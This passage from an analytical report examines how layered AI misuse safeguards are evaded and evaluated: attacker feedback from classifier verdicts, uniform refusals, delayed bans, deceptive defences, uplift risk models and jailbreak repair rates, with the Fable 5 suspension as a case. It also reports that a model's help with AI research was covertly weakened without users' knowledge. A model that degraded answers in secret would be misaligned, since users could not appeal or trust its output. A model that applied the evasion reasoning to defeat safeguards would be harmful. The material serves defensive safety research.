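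This calculation assumes that the attacker can see each layer's verdict and that the partial solutions still work when combined. An attacker who can't see the verdicts can't tell which variants to keep, and if the solutions don't combine, knowing how to pass each layer separately doesn't produce a request that passes both.

Suppose, as an intermediate case, that nine times out of ten, adding the solution for the second layer spoils the solution for the first. The attacker then needs about 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 tries. At 15 tries per account, 10,000 tries would use up about 667 accounts, 1,100 would use about 73, and 200 would use about 13.

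Layers that read different information fail together less often, but they are also easier for an attacker to defeat one at a time. For example, getting a vetted account doesn't restrict how the attacker words a prompt, and the provider can't hide the verdict, because the applicant either gets the account or doesn't. The effort needed to pass such layers mostly adds up instead of multiplying. Two classifiers that read the same text may be harder to defeat separately, though one disguise may defeat both. A provider needs diverse layers and must also control what attackers can learn about each one.

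In a study presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that layered safeguards can be much less secure than they first appear.

### Fable 5's published categories

In July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed account of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block, in the same post as its severity scale for jailbreaks. It sorts requests into four categories:

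| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Gathering public information about systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
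| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, reverse engineering malware | Allow, apart from mistaken blocks in the safety margin |

A fifth list covers subjects outside the scope of these classifiers, such as fraud without malware and cheating in games. Separate classifiers block some of them, and Anthropic doesn't consider others harmful.

The lists help customers. A firm that sells penetration tests can see before it pays that Fable 5 will block its main work. A programmer whose debugging request triggers a classifier can tell that the block is a mistake rather than policy, and can report it.

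Outside reviewers need the lists even more, because they can't count errors without knowing what the provider intended. If a classifier blocks a request to analyse malware, the block is a false positive under Anthropic's categories but would be correct under a policy that banned all discussion of malware. Reviewers can also dispute the policy itself. For example, Anthropic prohibits help with evading security software, while acknowledging that defenders regularly do this. It has invited comments on where it sets these limits and set up a programme for researchers to submit possible jailbreaks.

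An attacker learns less, because most criminals would have guessed that the classifiers block ransomware. The exceptions are probably more useful to them, such as the rule that finding a flaw is acceptable if other models can find it too, and the list of subjects the cyber classifiers don't cover. The lists describe what Anthropic wants the classifiers to do, but a jailbreak relies on the classifiers' mistakes. The lists contain no thresholds, training examples or error rates for particular disguises.

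Anthropic can also make a block less informative to the attacker by increasing the safety margin. Suppose an attacker thinks there is an even chance that a disguise hides a request's purpose. The classifier blocks every harmful request that it recognises, plus 5% of innocent-looking ones on the same subject. After a block, the attacker can be 95% sure that the disguise failed. If a larger margin raises the 5% to 40%, the attacker can be only 71% sure, and may discard a disguise that works. But the classifier then also blocks 40% of honest users' requests on that subject, which is a lot of disruption for the sake of confusing a few attackers.

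Published boundaries also go out of date. Anthropic warned that the classifiers might change, and with Fable 5.1 it let everyone search source code for vulnerabilities. An attacker who relies on old observations may try methods that no longer work or overlook newly allowed ones.

### Hiding the feedback

A provider can make every refusal look the same, whichever layer produced it. In the two-layer example, a perfectly *uniform refusal* would raise the attacker's average from 200 tries back to 10,000. The provider also has to make all refusals take the same time, which slows down every request that an early layer could have rejected at once.

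Uniform refusals also confuse honest users, who can't tell whether to reword a question, apply for vetted access or give up. Anthropic reduces this uncertainty by notifying users when it diverts their requests. Bai says these notices covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry at launch. A compromise would be to tell users which subject caused the block and how to appeal, without identifying the layer that blocked the request.

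*Randomised checks* make it harder for an attacker to predict the next result, but how much they help depends on how often the provider makes the random choice. Suppose a provider has three classifiers, and an attacker has a disguise that beats only one of them. If the provider picks a classifier at random for each request, the attacker gets through on one try in three on average. If it randomly assigns each account one classifier for a month, repeating a blocked request on the same account that month achieves nothing, and the attacker needs three accounts on average. Running all three classifiers on every request would stop this disguise, so randomising makes sense only if running all three would cost too much or block too many honest users.

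Random choice is more clearly useful for human review, as in the proposal by Kim and colleagues for auditing ratings. If analysts review a random 5% of accounts each week, an account that stays active for ten weeks has a 40% chance of review, however much its owner knows about the classifiers. But the analysts will also read many innocent people's conversations. If the classifiers vary between accounts, two customers can get different results for the same request, which makes faults hard for them or an outside tester to reproduce.

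*Delayed bans* hide which request led to the ban, but the account keeps working in the meantime. In the earlier example, an account lasted 15 tries and an attacker with a 0.1% success rate needed 67 accounts per success. If that attacker makes 20 tries a day and the provider waits a week before closing an account, each account lasts 155 tries, and the attacker needs only six or seven. To offset the extra tries, the confusion caused by the delay would have to cut the success rate per try about tenfold.

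Delaying a ban by a few hours gives the attacker only three or four more tries and may hide almost as much as a longer delay. But even a few hours could be too long against software that makes thousands of tries a day. Honest customers also find a late ban harder to contest, because they may not remember what they asked.

### Misleading the attacker

A provider could go further and give attackers false information. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse this option in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*. The machine-learning conference ICML lists the paper for 2026 under a new title, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills*.

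In this game, an attacker has a harmful goal and hides it with a disguise, which may combine several techniques. The defender divides a fixed budget among goal-disguise pairs. One unit assigned to a pair stops every attempt that uses it, and a fraction of a unit stops that fraction of attempts.

Suppose there are six equally common goals and 30 disguises, and the defender has three units of budget. Attackers choose the least protected disguise for their goal, so the defender has to protect all 30 equally. Spreading the three units over all 30 disguises for a single goal stops 10% of the attempts at that goal and none of the others, so attackers succeed 98.3% of the time. If attackers can also combine any two disguises, the defender has 435 pairs to protect as well, and attackers succeed 99.9% of the time.

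Now suppose the defender convinces attackers that one disguise works best, perhaps by appearing to accept requests that use it while returning harmless, uninformative text. Every attacker then uses that disguise, and three units are enough to block it completely for three of the six goals. The attackers' success rate falls to 50%, however many other disguises exist.

In general, with a budget of *c* units and *S* disguises, the success rate without deception is

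1 − (*c*/*S*) × (share of attackers with the most common goal).

With deception, for a whole number of units, it is

1 − (combined share of attackers with the *c* most common goals).

Wu and colleagues prove that the rate with deception is never higher than the rate without it. They assume that the defence budget is fixed, that protection against one disguise gives none against any other, and that every answer that gets through is worth the same to the attacker. They also assume that attackers completely trust the false weak point.

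The assumption about trust matters less in this example than one might expect. Attackers who don't believe the deception always succeed, because the defender uses no other disguises. But the ordinary defence was nearly useless, so deception still lowers the overall success rate if more than one attacker in 30 believes it.

That weakness comes from assuming that protection doesn't transfer between disguises. Suppose instead that an ordinary classifier stops 90% of attacks whatever the disguise. Moving the defender's whole budget to the false weak point would then help only if more than 90% of attackers believed the deception, even if the defender stopped all of those who did. Wu and colleagues also study a version of the game with some transfer, but their theorem on deception doesn't cover it.

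Their experiment doesn't test whether attackers would believe the deception either, because it forced the attack program to use the disguises that the defences handled best. The program's success fell by between 40% and 71% on four older models. This shows how much attackers lose by using those disguises, but a provider would still have to trick them into doing so.

The game also leaves out honest users, who could suffer more from misleading answers than from any other measure in this section. In the earlier example with ten million sessions a month, if a provider gave misleading answers in all flagged sessions, at least 99% of those answers would go to honest users. A hospital pharmacist or a network administrator might act on a misleading answer, whereas a refusal would have sent them to another source.

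A provider could reserve deception for when it is almost certain that a user is an attacker. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, honest users would still receive misleading answers in about 100 sessions a month, and everyone else would have some reason to doubt the model. Wu and colleagues suggest that attackers would struggle to distinguish a fabricated answer from an ordinary AI error, but customers and outside testers would have the same difficulty.

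Reactions to a milder measure suggest how customers might respond. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic, without telling users, weakened the model's help with frontier AI research and with distillation (training another model on its answers). Bai reports that Anthropic estimated this affected about 0.03% of traffic. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the practice unacceptable, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the hidden restrictions secret sabotage. A researcher who doesn't know an answer was weakened can't appeal or switch to another model, and may draw the wrong conclusion from an experiment.

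### Secrecy as one more delay

Cryptographers design systems to stay secure even if opponents know everything except the key, a principle named after the 19th-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. A provider that follows this principle assumes that attackers will eventually learn how its safeguards work, through leaks, former employees or their own tests.

An AI classifier has nothing quite like a cryptographic key. Attackers can learn something about a classifier from every response, whereas wrong guesses at a good key reveal almost nothing about the right one. The provider can retrain the classifier, but that takes longer than changing a password. Providers also lack information about attackers. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) models security as a game in which each side forms beliefs about the other's secrets, methods and beliefs. A provider can therefore improve its position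 by learning about attackers as well as by hiding information from them.

Keeping details secret can still delay attackers. Suppose attackers would take 100 days on average to find a weakness if the provider published nothing, and 50 days if it published a full description of its safeguards. The provider's own testers would take 100 days on average in either case. If both sides search at constant rates, publication raises the attackers' chance of finding the weakness first from 50% to 67%. But if outside reviewers use the description to help the provider, and together they find the weakness in 50 days on average, the attackers' chance falls back to 50%. In this model, disclosure lowers the attackers' chance of finding the weakness first whenever it speeds up defenders by a larger factor than attackers.

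Whether a provider should disclose information about its safeguards probably depends on the information. Customers need to know which uses the provider blocks, and attackers could discover much of this with a few requests. Few customers need the exact thresholds, the training examples or the list of accounts under review, and these could save an attacker thousands of queries. The provider can show these details to outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement.

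A provider can measure how much it relies on secrecy by hiring two equally skilled red teams and giving only one of them its internal documentation. If the informed team needs five hours to find a universal jailbreak and the other needs 100, the 95-hour difference depends on information that could leak in a day. The provider should base its safety claim on the five hours and treat the other 95 as extra time to catch the attacker.

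## Turning attack effort into an estimate of risk

Safeguards that take five hours to evade may give plenty of protection against one kind of harm and far too little against another, depending on how many people try, how long they are willing to keep trying, and how far they would get without the model. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues combines these factors with red-team results in an *uplift model*, which estimates the expected damage per year. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* calls this link between red-team results and damage the main contribution of the safety case, which AISI staff helped to write, and presents it as one possible path.

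### From time to damage

The model starts with threat experts' estimates of how many attempts novices make a year (*a*), how much damage a successful attempt does on average (*D*), and how long novices will persist before giving up. Clymer and colleagues call the last of these the *willingness to pay* distribution, although it measures time rather than money. The density of attempts that last *t* days is *f*(*t*). A *time-cost curve* gives the probability that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends *t* days on it.

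There are three time-cost curves. The curve p_none(*t*) applies if the developer doesn't release the AI model, p_pre(*t*) if it releases the model without safeguards, and p_post(*t*) if it releases the model with them. The expected damage in a year is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *p* is whichever curve applies. The integral averages the chance of success over all the lengths of time that attackers persist. Uplift is the damage calculated with p_post minus the damage calculated with p_none.

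The paper's formula for the risk without AI contains p_pre, apparently by mistake. It should contain the curve p_none, which the paper defines for this purpose and all the figures below use. Using p_pre would compare the protected model with an unprotected one, so almost any safeguard would seem to make the world safer than having no model.

Nobody can observe p_post before release, so the developer derives it from p_pre and the red team's results. Suppose a novice with an unprotected model makes *Q* requests a day, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, the novice also needs *E*(*r*) days to get those requests past them, which is the evasion time that the red team measured. Clymer and colleagues assume that the novice has then made the same progress as someone without that obstacle:

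p_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = p_pre(*r*/*Q*).

For example, a novice who makes two requests a day takes 30 days to make 60 requests. If evasion takes another 30 days, the novice's chance of success after 60 days is the same as it would be after 30 days with an unprotected model.

### A worked example

Suppose novices make 100 attempts a year, of which 70 last 30 days, 25 last 100 days and 5 last 300 days. Suppose also that each day of work adds 0.0001 to an attempt's chance of success without AI and 0.0005 with an unprotected model. The attempts add up to 6,100 days, so the expected number of successes a year is 6,100 × 0.0001 = 0.61 without AI and 6,100 × 0.0005 = 3.05 with an unprotected model. In practice, the chance of success probably rises more slowly at first, because a project has to be nearly complete before it can succeed.

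How much safeguards reduce the total of 3.05 depends on how attackers evade them. If attackers must disguise each request in a new way, evasion might double all their working time. A 100-day attempt would then achieve what 50 days would with an unprotected model, and the total would fall to 1.53.

Attackers might instead need a universal jailbreak that takes 40 days to find and then keeps working. A 100-day attempt then has 60 productive days left. People who would give up within 40 days never get any help from the model. If these people realise this and work without AI from the start, the total is 1.61. But if somebody publishes the jailbreak and the developer can't fix it, evasion takes no time and the total is 3.05 again.

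| Situation | 70 attempts of 30 days | 25 attempts of 100 days | 5 attempts of 300 days | Expected successes | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.61 | – |
| Evasion doubles working time | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 1.53 | 0.92 |
| Jailbreak costs 40 days once | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Jailbreak is free to all | 1.05 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 3.05 | 2.44 |

Total uplift is similar for doubled working time and for the 40-day jailbreak, but it comes from different attackers. When evasion doubles working time, about a third of the uplift comes from the 30-day attempts. With the 40-day jailbreak, those attempts contribute nothing, and all the uplift comes from the 30 most persistent attackers. A developer facing the 40-day jailbreak should therefore look for accounts that behave suspiciously for weeks, and fix jailbreaks before anyone can use them for months.

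The 40-day estimate also depends more on how many very persistent people there are. Five more attempts of 300 days would raise its uplift from 1.00 to 1.50, but would raise the uplift from 0.92 to 1.14 in the estimate where evasion doubles working time.

Taken literally, the equation for p_post gives 1.40 successes with the 40-day jailbreak instead of 1.61. It gives anyone who quits within 40 days no chance of success, as if the safeguards stopped them from working without AI. The developer should therefore use the higher of p_post and p_none. In this example, anyone who plans to spend fewer than 50 days does better without the model. This correction slightly overstates the risk, since some people will waste a month looking for a jailbreak before they give up.

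If each success does $50 million of damage, the uplift is about $46 million a year when evasion doubles working time, $50 million when a jailbreak takes 40 days of work, and $122 million when it takes none. A developer with a threshold of $60 million could release the model unless it expected attackers to get a jailbreak without any work.

The model can also compare safeguards with other measures, such as hardening infrastructure. Clymer and colleagues represent these measures as reducing either the damage per successful attack or the chance of success. If evading safeguards doubles attackers' working time, halving the damage per successful attack would save $38 million a year. Perfect safeguards would save only slightly more, $46 million, because they would not stop attackers who would have succeeded without AI.

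### Testing the six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative.

Clymer and colleagues assume that novices can't succeed in less than two weeks. This assumption suits long projects but not harms that need only a few good answers. In the earlier example of three testers, one got a first answer after 14 hours and ten answers after 140. If one answer is enough, these safeguards add less than two working days and barely shift the curve. They agree that their argument is hard to make for such harms. Where a category contains many routes to harm, they suggest testing requests that are unusually easy to get answered or unusually close to harmless uses. If attackers can't get those answered, they probably can't get the others answered either. Testing these requests helps cover more routes,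 but it doesn't give the developer more time to react.

The assumption of a fixed number of attempts is harder to defend. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, points out that someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. Each newcomer the model attracts adds more uplift than someone who would have tried anyway, because the newcomer would have done no harm without the model. If evasion doubles working time, 50 extra attempts with the same mix of durations raise the uplift from 0.92 to 1.68. Assuming 150 attempts both with and without the model, as a developer might do to be conservative, gives only 1.37.

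Attempts are also assumed to be independent, which is false if one person spends 40 days finding a jailbreak and everyone else copies it. Clymer and colleagues therefore let the red team search social media and spend money on black markets, so that it finds shared or purchasable jailbreaks as quickly as attackers do. That works once a jailbreak is in circulation. Before then, the developer has to allow for the chance that somebody will release one, a sudden failure that Clymer and colleagues simulate separately. As a rough calculation, if there is a 20% chance that a free jailbreak is available all year, and finding one otherwise takes each attacker 40 days, the expected uplift is 0.8 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 2.44 = 1.29.

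Another assumption is that AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimated AI's effects in nine cyber-attack scenarios and found that the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage all contributed to the increase in risk, with none consistently the main cause. In the case where evasion doubles working time, if AI also made each successful attack 20% more damaging, the uplift would rise from $46 million to $61 million, just over the threshold.

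Clymer and colleagues also assume that novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unprotected model. Real attackers can put the easiest or most useful requests first, though Clymer and colleagues reply that testers may do the same. They warn that giving testers requests in a random order could understate the risk if that order is harder than the one attackers would follow. A more realistic alternative is to work out the likely order and start different testers at different points in it.

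This reply doesn't cover attackers who skip some requests. Suppose a project has ten tasks, and an unprotected model would save nine days on one task and one day on each of the others. Evading the safeguards takes two days per request. A novice who asks for help with all ten tasks spends 20 days on evasion to save 18, so the model appears useless. But a novice who asks only about the task with the nine-day saving spends two days on evasion to save nine.

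The last assumption is that novices make a fixed number of requests a day and wouldn't benefit from more. Clymer and colleagues recommend setting this number to the most that would be useful at any stage, and suggest that a developer willing to study the threat in more detail could let it vary over time. A high number is conservative in tests of how well the developer patches jailbreaks, because testers can use each jailbreak more often before the next update.

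In the equation for p_post, however, assuming too many requests per working day can make the risk look too low. If evasion adds half a day to each request, it doubles the time needed by an attacker who would otherwise make two requests per day, but adds only half to the time needed by one who would make one. A developer that assumes two requests per day when the true number is one will predict 1.53 successes instead of 2.03.

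### Attackers who use another model

The baseline curve p_none has to include help from other AI models, because an attacker may use one instead. Clymer and colleagues let the red team use such models, but that accounts only for the models' help in evading safeguards.

Suppose a weaker open-weight model has no working safeguards and adds 0.0003 per day to the chance of success. The baseline is then 1.83 successes a year rather than 0.61. If evasion doubles working time, the stronger model adds only 0.00025 per day, so attackers have no reason to switch to it and its uplift is zero. If attackers instead spend 40 days once on a jailbreak, only the 300-day attempts benefit from the stronger model, and its uplift is 0.20 successes a year.

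Attackers can also use the open-weight model for most of the work and evade the stronger model's safeguards only for the steps that need the stronger model, much as the attackers did in Brown and colleagues' tests. The stronger model can then provide some uplift even if using it for the whole project would be slower than using the open-weight model.

Switching to a less protected model may take little effort, since FAR.AI jailbroke the least protected models easily. If those models are good enough for the attacker's purpose, strong safeguards on another model mostly change which model the attacker uses.

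This makes responsibility hard to measure. If two developers release equally capable models without safeguards, each can truthfully say that its model adds nothing while the other is available. Together, the two models raise expected successes from 0.61 to 3.05. If only one developer adds safeguards, attackers use the other's model and the total stays at 3.05. Uplift over existing models is the right measure for a developer deciding whether to release one more model, but a government considering a rule for every developer needs to know the uplift over having no such models.

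### Ranges instead of single values

All the inputs are uncertain, so a single figure for uplift is misleadingly precise. The developer can instead use *Monte Carlo simulation*, as in adversarial risk analysis, drawing the inputs from their ranges thousands of times and calculating the uplift each time. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is.

The next table uses invented ranges for the case where evasion doubles working time. Its last column gives each input's share of the variance in the logarithm of the result.

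| Input | Central value | 90% range | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage per success | $50 million | $5 million to $500 million | 57% |
| Attempts a year | 100 | 20 to 500 | 28% |
| Increase in success probability per day | 0.00015 | 0.00005 to 0.00045 | 13% |
| Average days per attempt | 61 | 41 to 92 | 2% |

If the four inputs are independent and lognormal (bell curves on a logarithmic scale), the median uplift is $46 million a year and the 90% range is about $2 million to $960 million. Multiplying the four low values together, and then the four high values, would give a range of $0.2 million to $10 billion, which is far too wide because four independent inputs are seldom all extreme in the same direction.

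The mean is about $250 million, more than five times the median, because a few very bad combinations pull it up. Clymer and colleagues define their risk threshold in terms of expected harm, so the developer has to compare the mean with its $60 million limit. The model passed on central values alone but failed once the developer included the uncertainty.

Better red-teaming would barely narrow this range, because it improves only the estimate of the increase in success probability. Even if the developer knew that increase exactly, the top of the range would be 17 times the median instead of 21 times. However, the number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out when a developer compares two configurations against the same attackers. The developer may therefore know with some confidence which configuration is safer, without knowing the risk of either to within a factor of ten.

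The model also needs a distribution of evasion times. Suppose half of all attackers find a jailbreak immediately and the other half need 80 days. The average is 40 days, but the expected number of successes is 2.03, compared with 1.61 if every attacker needed 40 days. Attackers who face a long delay can work without AI, so delaying them further prevents little harm and doesn't make up for the attackers who find a jailbreak immediately.

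Red-teaming can't measure the inputs that most affect the results of Righetti's model of a lone attacker causing an epidemic. Righetti ran 100,000 simulations and attributes the wide range of results mainly to the share of laboratory-trained biologists who would try to cause an epidemic and the severity of the worst epidemics. Righetti estimates that between 0.03 and 3 such biologists per million would try in a year. If AI gave people substantial help with laboratory work and planning, without safeguards, the annual probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the higher figure.

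Experts can also misjudge how much AI raises the chance of success. In a trial by the nonprofit Active Site, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. Of those with access to AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict these rates beforehand, and the median predictions were 27% with AI and 12% without it (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The trial provides little evidence about current models, but it shows how wrong an expert estimate of p_pre could be.

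The forecasters also considered a hypothetical trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Assuming this result raised their median estimate of the annual risk of a large human-caused outbreak only from 0.3% to 0.7%. They presumably thought obstacles other than laboratory skill would still stop most attacks.

### How other risk models describe attackers

Murray and colleagues estimate risk by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect on these inputs for one ransomware scenario, and a language model playing several experts did so for the other eight scenarios. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Each simulation run draws every input from one expert's estimates, so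 an expert's pessimism about several inputs carries through to the result. No single input dominated the uncertainty in their results, so the ranking in the table above shouldn't be generalised.

They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model, and suggest multiplying the risk estimate by the probability of getting such access as safeguards improve. That probability should apply only to the uplift, since attackers without access can still work without AI. In the worked example, an access probability of 38% would give the same uplift as evasion that doubles working time, and 41% would give the same uplift as the 40-day jailbreak. The two probabilities are close, and neither indicates that the 40-day jailbreak helps only persistent attackers.

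In two of the nine scenarios, current AI appeared to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the experts' overly narrow ranges. Attackers who can choose not to use a tool shouldn't do worse for having it unless they misjudge its value. This is also the reason for using the higher of p_post and p_none.

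Rodriguez and colleagues instead measure the resources attackers need. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 real incidents, identified the steps that take up at least a tenth of an attack's resources, and estimated how much AI reduces the resources needed for each. Like Clymer and colleagues, who use time, they treat effort as the central quantity. Their method also shows which step a safeguard should make harder.

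*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models new attempts as a fraction of the existing number and gives them their own success rate. For the hardest kinds of intrusion, this rate is lower than existing attackers' because AI attracts less skilled people, who mostly fail. Applying the existing rate to these newcomers would overstate the harm they cause.

Researchers can skip the attacker model and ask experts to estimate the overall risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 subject experts and 22 forecasters, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the study, reports that the forecasts fell close to the original level if governments required screening of DNA orders and AI models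 had safeguards. Experts can consider factors that a formula omits, but a developer can't recalculate the experts' estimate when a red team finds a faster jailbreak.

| Model | How AI changes the number of attempts | How safeguards enter |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | It doesn't | They add evasion time |
| Righetti | More people are able to try, and some groups are more willing | Left out, to show the risk without them |
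| Murray and colleagues | More or fewer attackers, and attempts by each | Left out, with a probability of access as a suggested addition |
| *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* | Adds a fraction of the existing number | A multiplier that depends on the release conditions and the type of attack |

Righetti suggests linking the chance of success to the number of people who try in a formal model. Clymer and colleagues' curves could supply the chance of success. Suppose that each time AI doubles an attacker's chance, ten more people try. There would be about 123 attempts a year with an unprotected model, but 113 if evading the safeguards doubled an attacker's working time. The safeguards would then prevent 2.03 successes a year, compared with 1.53 if the number of attempts were fixed, because they would discourage some people from starting and slow down the rest.

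## Updating the model after release

A risk estimate starts to go out of date on release day, because far more people can then look for ways past the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (12 June 2026), testers spent thousands of hours on the model before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, and the model reached hundreds of millions of people. If one in 10,000 of 100 million users each spent an hour trying to get past the safeguards, they would add 10,000 hours of searching.

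Most of these people mean no harm, but they may share findings that attackers can use, as Clymer and colleagues point out. Meanwhile, the provider repairs its safeguards and rival models improve, so the uplift can rise or fall from month to month.

### Response policies and a sudden failure

The hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues follows three policies:

1. Before release, it evaluates the model and its safeguards, and releases the model only if the estimated risk is below its threshold.
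2. After release, its red team keeps searching, for months at a time if necessary.
3. If an evaluation predicts that the risk will exceed the threshold, the developer corrects the deployment within one month. It improves the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access.

The third policy relies on a forecast because a developer that waited for the risk to cross the threshold could then spend a month above it. Clymer and colleagues say the month is an arbitrary stand-in for however long a developer conservatively expects to need, and they suggest holding drills before release to find out how long that is.

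A simulation is used to check whether updating the model within a month is fast enough for harms that take weeks or months to cause. Simulated novices start their attempts at random times. On a chosen day a universal jailbreak appears, and from then on the model behaves as if it had no safeguards. Novices who are partway through an attempt keep their progress. For example, if evading the safeguards had doubled a novice's working time, 60 days of work before the jailbreak counts as 30 days with an unprotected model, and the novice continues from there at full speed.

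Averaged over many runs, the annualised risk rises quickly after the jailbreak appears, crosses the threshold after three months and eventually levels off. A one-month response is therefore fast enough in this example if the developer notices the jailbreak within about two months.

The parameters are illustrative, and other values can give a very different answer. In the previous section's worked example, novices made 100 attempts a year, evasion doubled their working time, and the uplift was $46 million a year against a threshold of $60 million. Suppose a free jailbreak now raises the daily gain in an attempt's chance of success from 0.00025 to 0.0005. The shortest attempts last 30 days, so every attempt that ends *d* days later, for *d* up to 30, has had *d* days at the faster rate. The annualised number of successes is then higher by

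100 × *d* × 0.00025.

An increase of 0.285 successes a year is enough to reach the threshold, so the risk crosses it on the twelfth day. By day 30 the annualised uplift is about $83 million. The developer would have more time if it had started further below the threshold or if attempts took longer.

Clymer and colleagues compare the threshold with the annualised rate of expected damage, which is stricter than comparing it with the year's total. The rate can cross the threshold while the total stays below it. If the developer fixes the jailbreak after 30 days, the failure adds only about $6 million in expected damage, for a total of $52 million.

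The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. News of it would probably attract some new attackers, but in the worked example nobody who started after the jailbreak appeared could finish within 30 days. Newcomers would therefore raise the later risk without making the crossing happen sooner.

### How long repairs take

Majumdar and Chavan prove how quickly testing and repair can remove a fixed set of *N* possible attacks. They assume that in each round, testers have a probability of at least ε of finding any given attack that still works, and that before the next round, the provider permanently blocks every attack found.

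A given attack then survives one round with probability at most 1 − ε, and *t* rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^*t*. The chance that at least one of the *N* attacks survives can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so

P(any attack remains after *t* rounds) ≤ *N*(1 − ε)^*t*.

The attacks don't have to be independent. Since 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), the provider can be 95% confident of having repaired everything after

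*t* ≥ ln(*N*/0.05) ÷ ε

rounds. With 1,000 attacks and ε = 1%, this is ln(20,000) ÷ 0.01, or 991 rounds. (Solving the original inequality without the approximation gives 986.) At one round a day, that is 2.7 years, longer than most models stay in service.

Most of the repairs happen in the first half of the work. After 500 rounds, the expected number of remaining attacks is at most seven. The number of rounds depends less on how many attacks there are than on how hard they are to find. Starting with a million attacks instead of a thousand would raise the total to 1,682 rounds, while keeping a thousand attacks and cutting ε to 0.1% would raise it to 9,904.

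Repairs that stop a whole family of attacks can save a provider many rounds of testing. Suppose the provider tests one of 1,000 attacks at random in each round. If each repair stops only the attack just tested, the provider needs about 7,485 rounds on average to stop them all. If the attacks belong to 50 families of 20 and each repair stops a whole family, it needs about 225 rounds.

The guarantee changes when the set of attacks keeps growing, for example because a new version of the model accepts longer conversations or can use more tools. Majumdar and Chavan show that the provider will still eventually repair any particular attack, provided the testers keep a minimum chance of finding it, but the provider may never reach a point where no attack works. If ten new attacks become possible each round and testers find 1% of the unrepaired ones, the number of unrepaired attacks settles at around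 1,000, and an attacker needs only one.

Testers can also lose interest. If the chance of finding an attack in round *t* falls as 1/*t*, starting from the second round, somebody will still find it eventually, but if the chance falls as 1/*t*², there is a 50% chance that nobody ever will. A provider that cuts its red team's hours every month may therefore leave some attacks open permanently.

Real repairs break the theorem's assumptions in several ways. For example, a patch may stop one wording of an attack but miss a paraphrase. Majumdar and Chavan can allow for patches that sometimes fail, as long as failed patches don't undo earlier protection. If half of the patches work, the 991 rounds become 1,981.

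It is harder to guarantee that blocked attacks stay blocked, because further training can weaken refusals that used to work. Deliberately loosening a safeguard creates a similar risk. When Anthropic reduced its biology blocks in August, it rewrote the rules that tell the classifier what to block and retrained it. The company then verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. But the theorem requires the new classifier to block every attack the old one stopped. A provider can test this by rerunning all its recorded attacks after each update, but that won't reveal whether the update has reopened an attack that nobody had recorded.

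### The suspension of Fable 5

The events of June 2026 show what one repair involved. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic. The date of Amazon's warning comes from Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, which summarises reporting by other outlets.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
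| 11 June | Amazon raises concerns with senior US officials |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic closes both models to all customers |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

Fable 5 was available for three days, and access was then closed for about 19 days. Accounts of the last hours before the order differ. Financial Express cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. It also cites a source familiar with Anthropic's position, who told Fortune that the company was suddenly given 90 minutes and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat.

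The two sides also disagreed about what the Amazon researchers had found. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government described a jailbreak that gave Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos. On the day of the order, Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic later ran tests, described in the first section, and named eight models that could reproduce the one exploit in the report.

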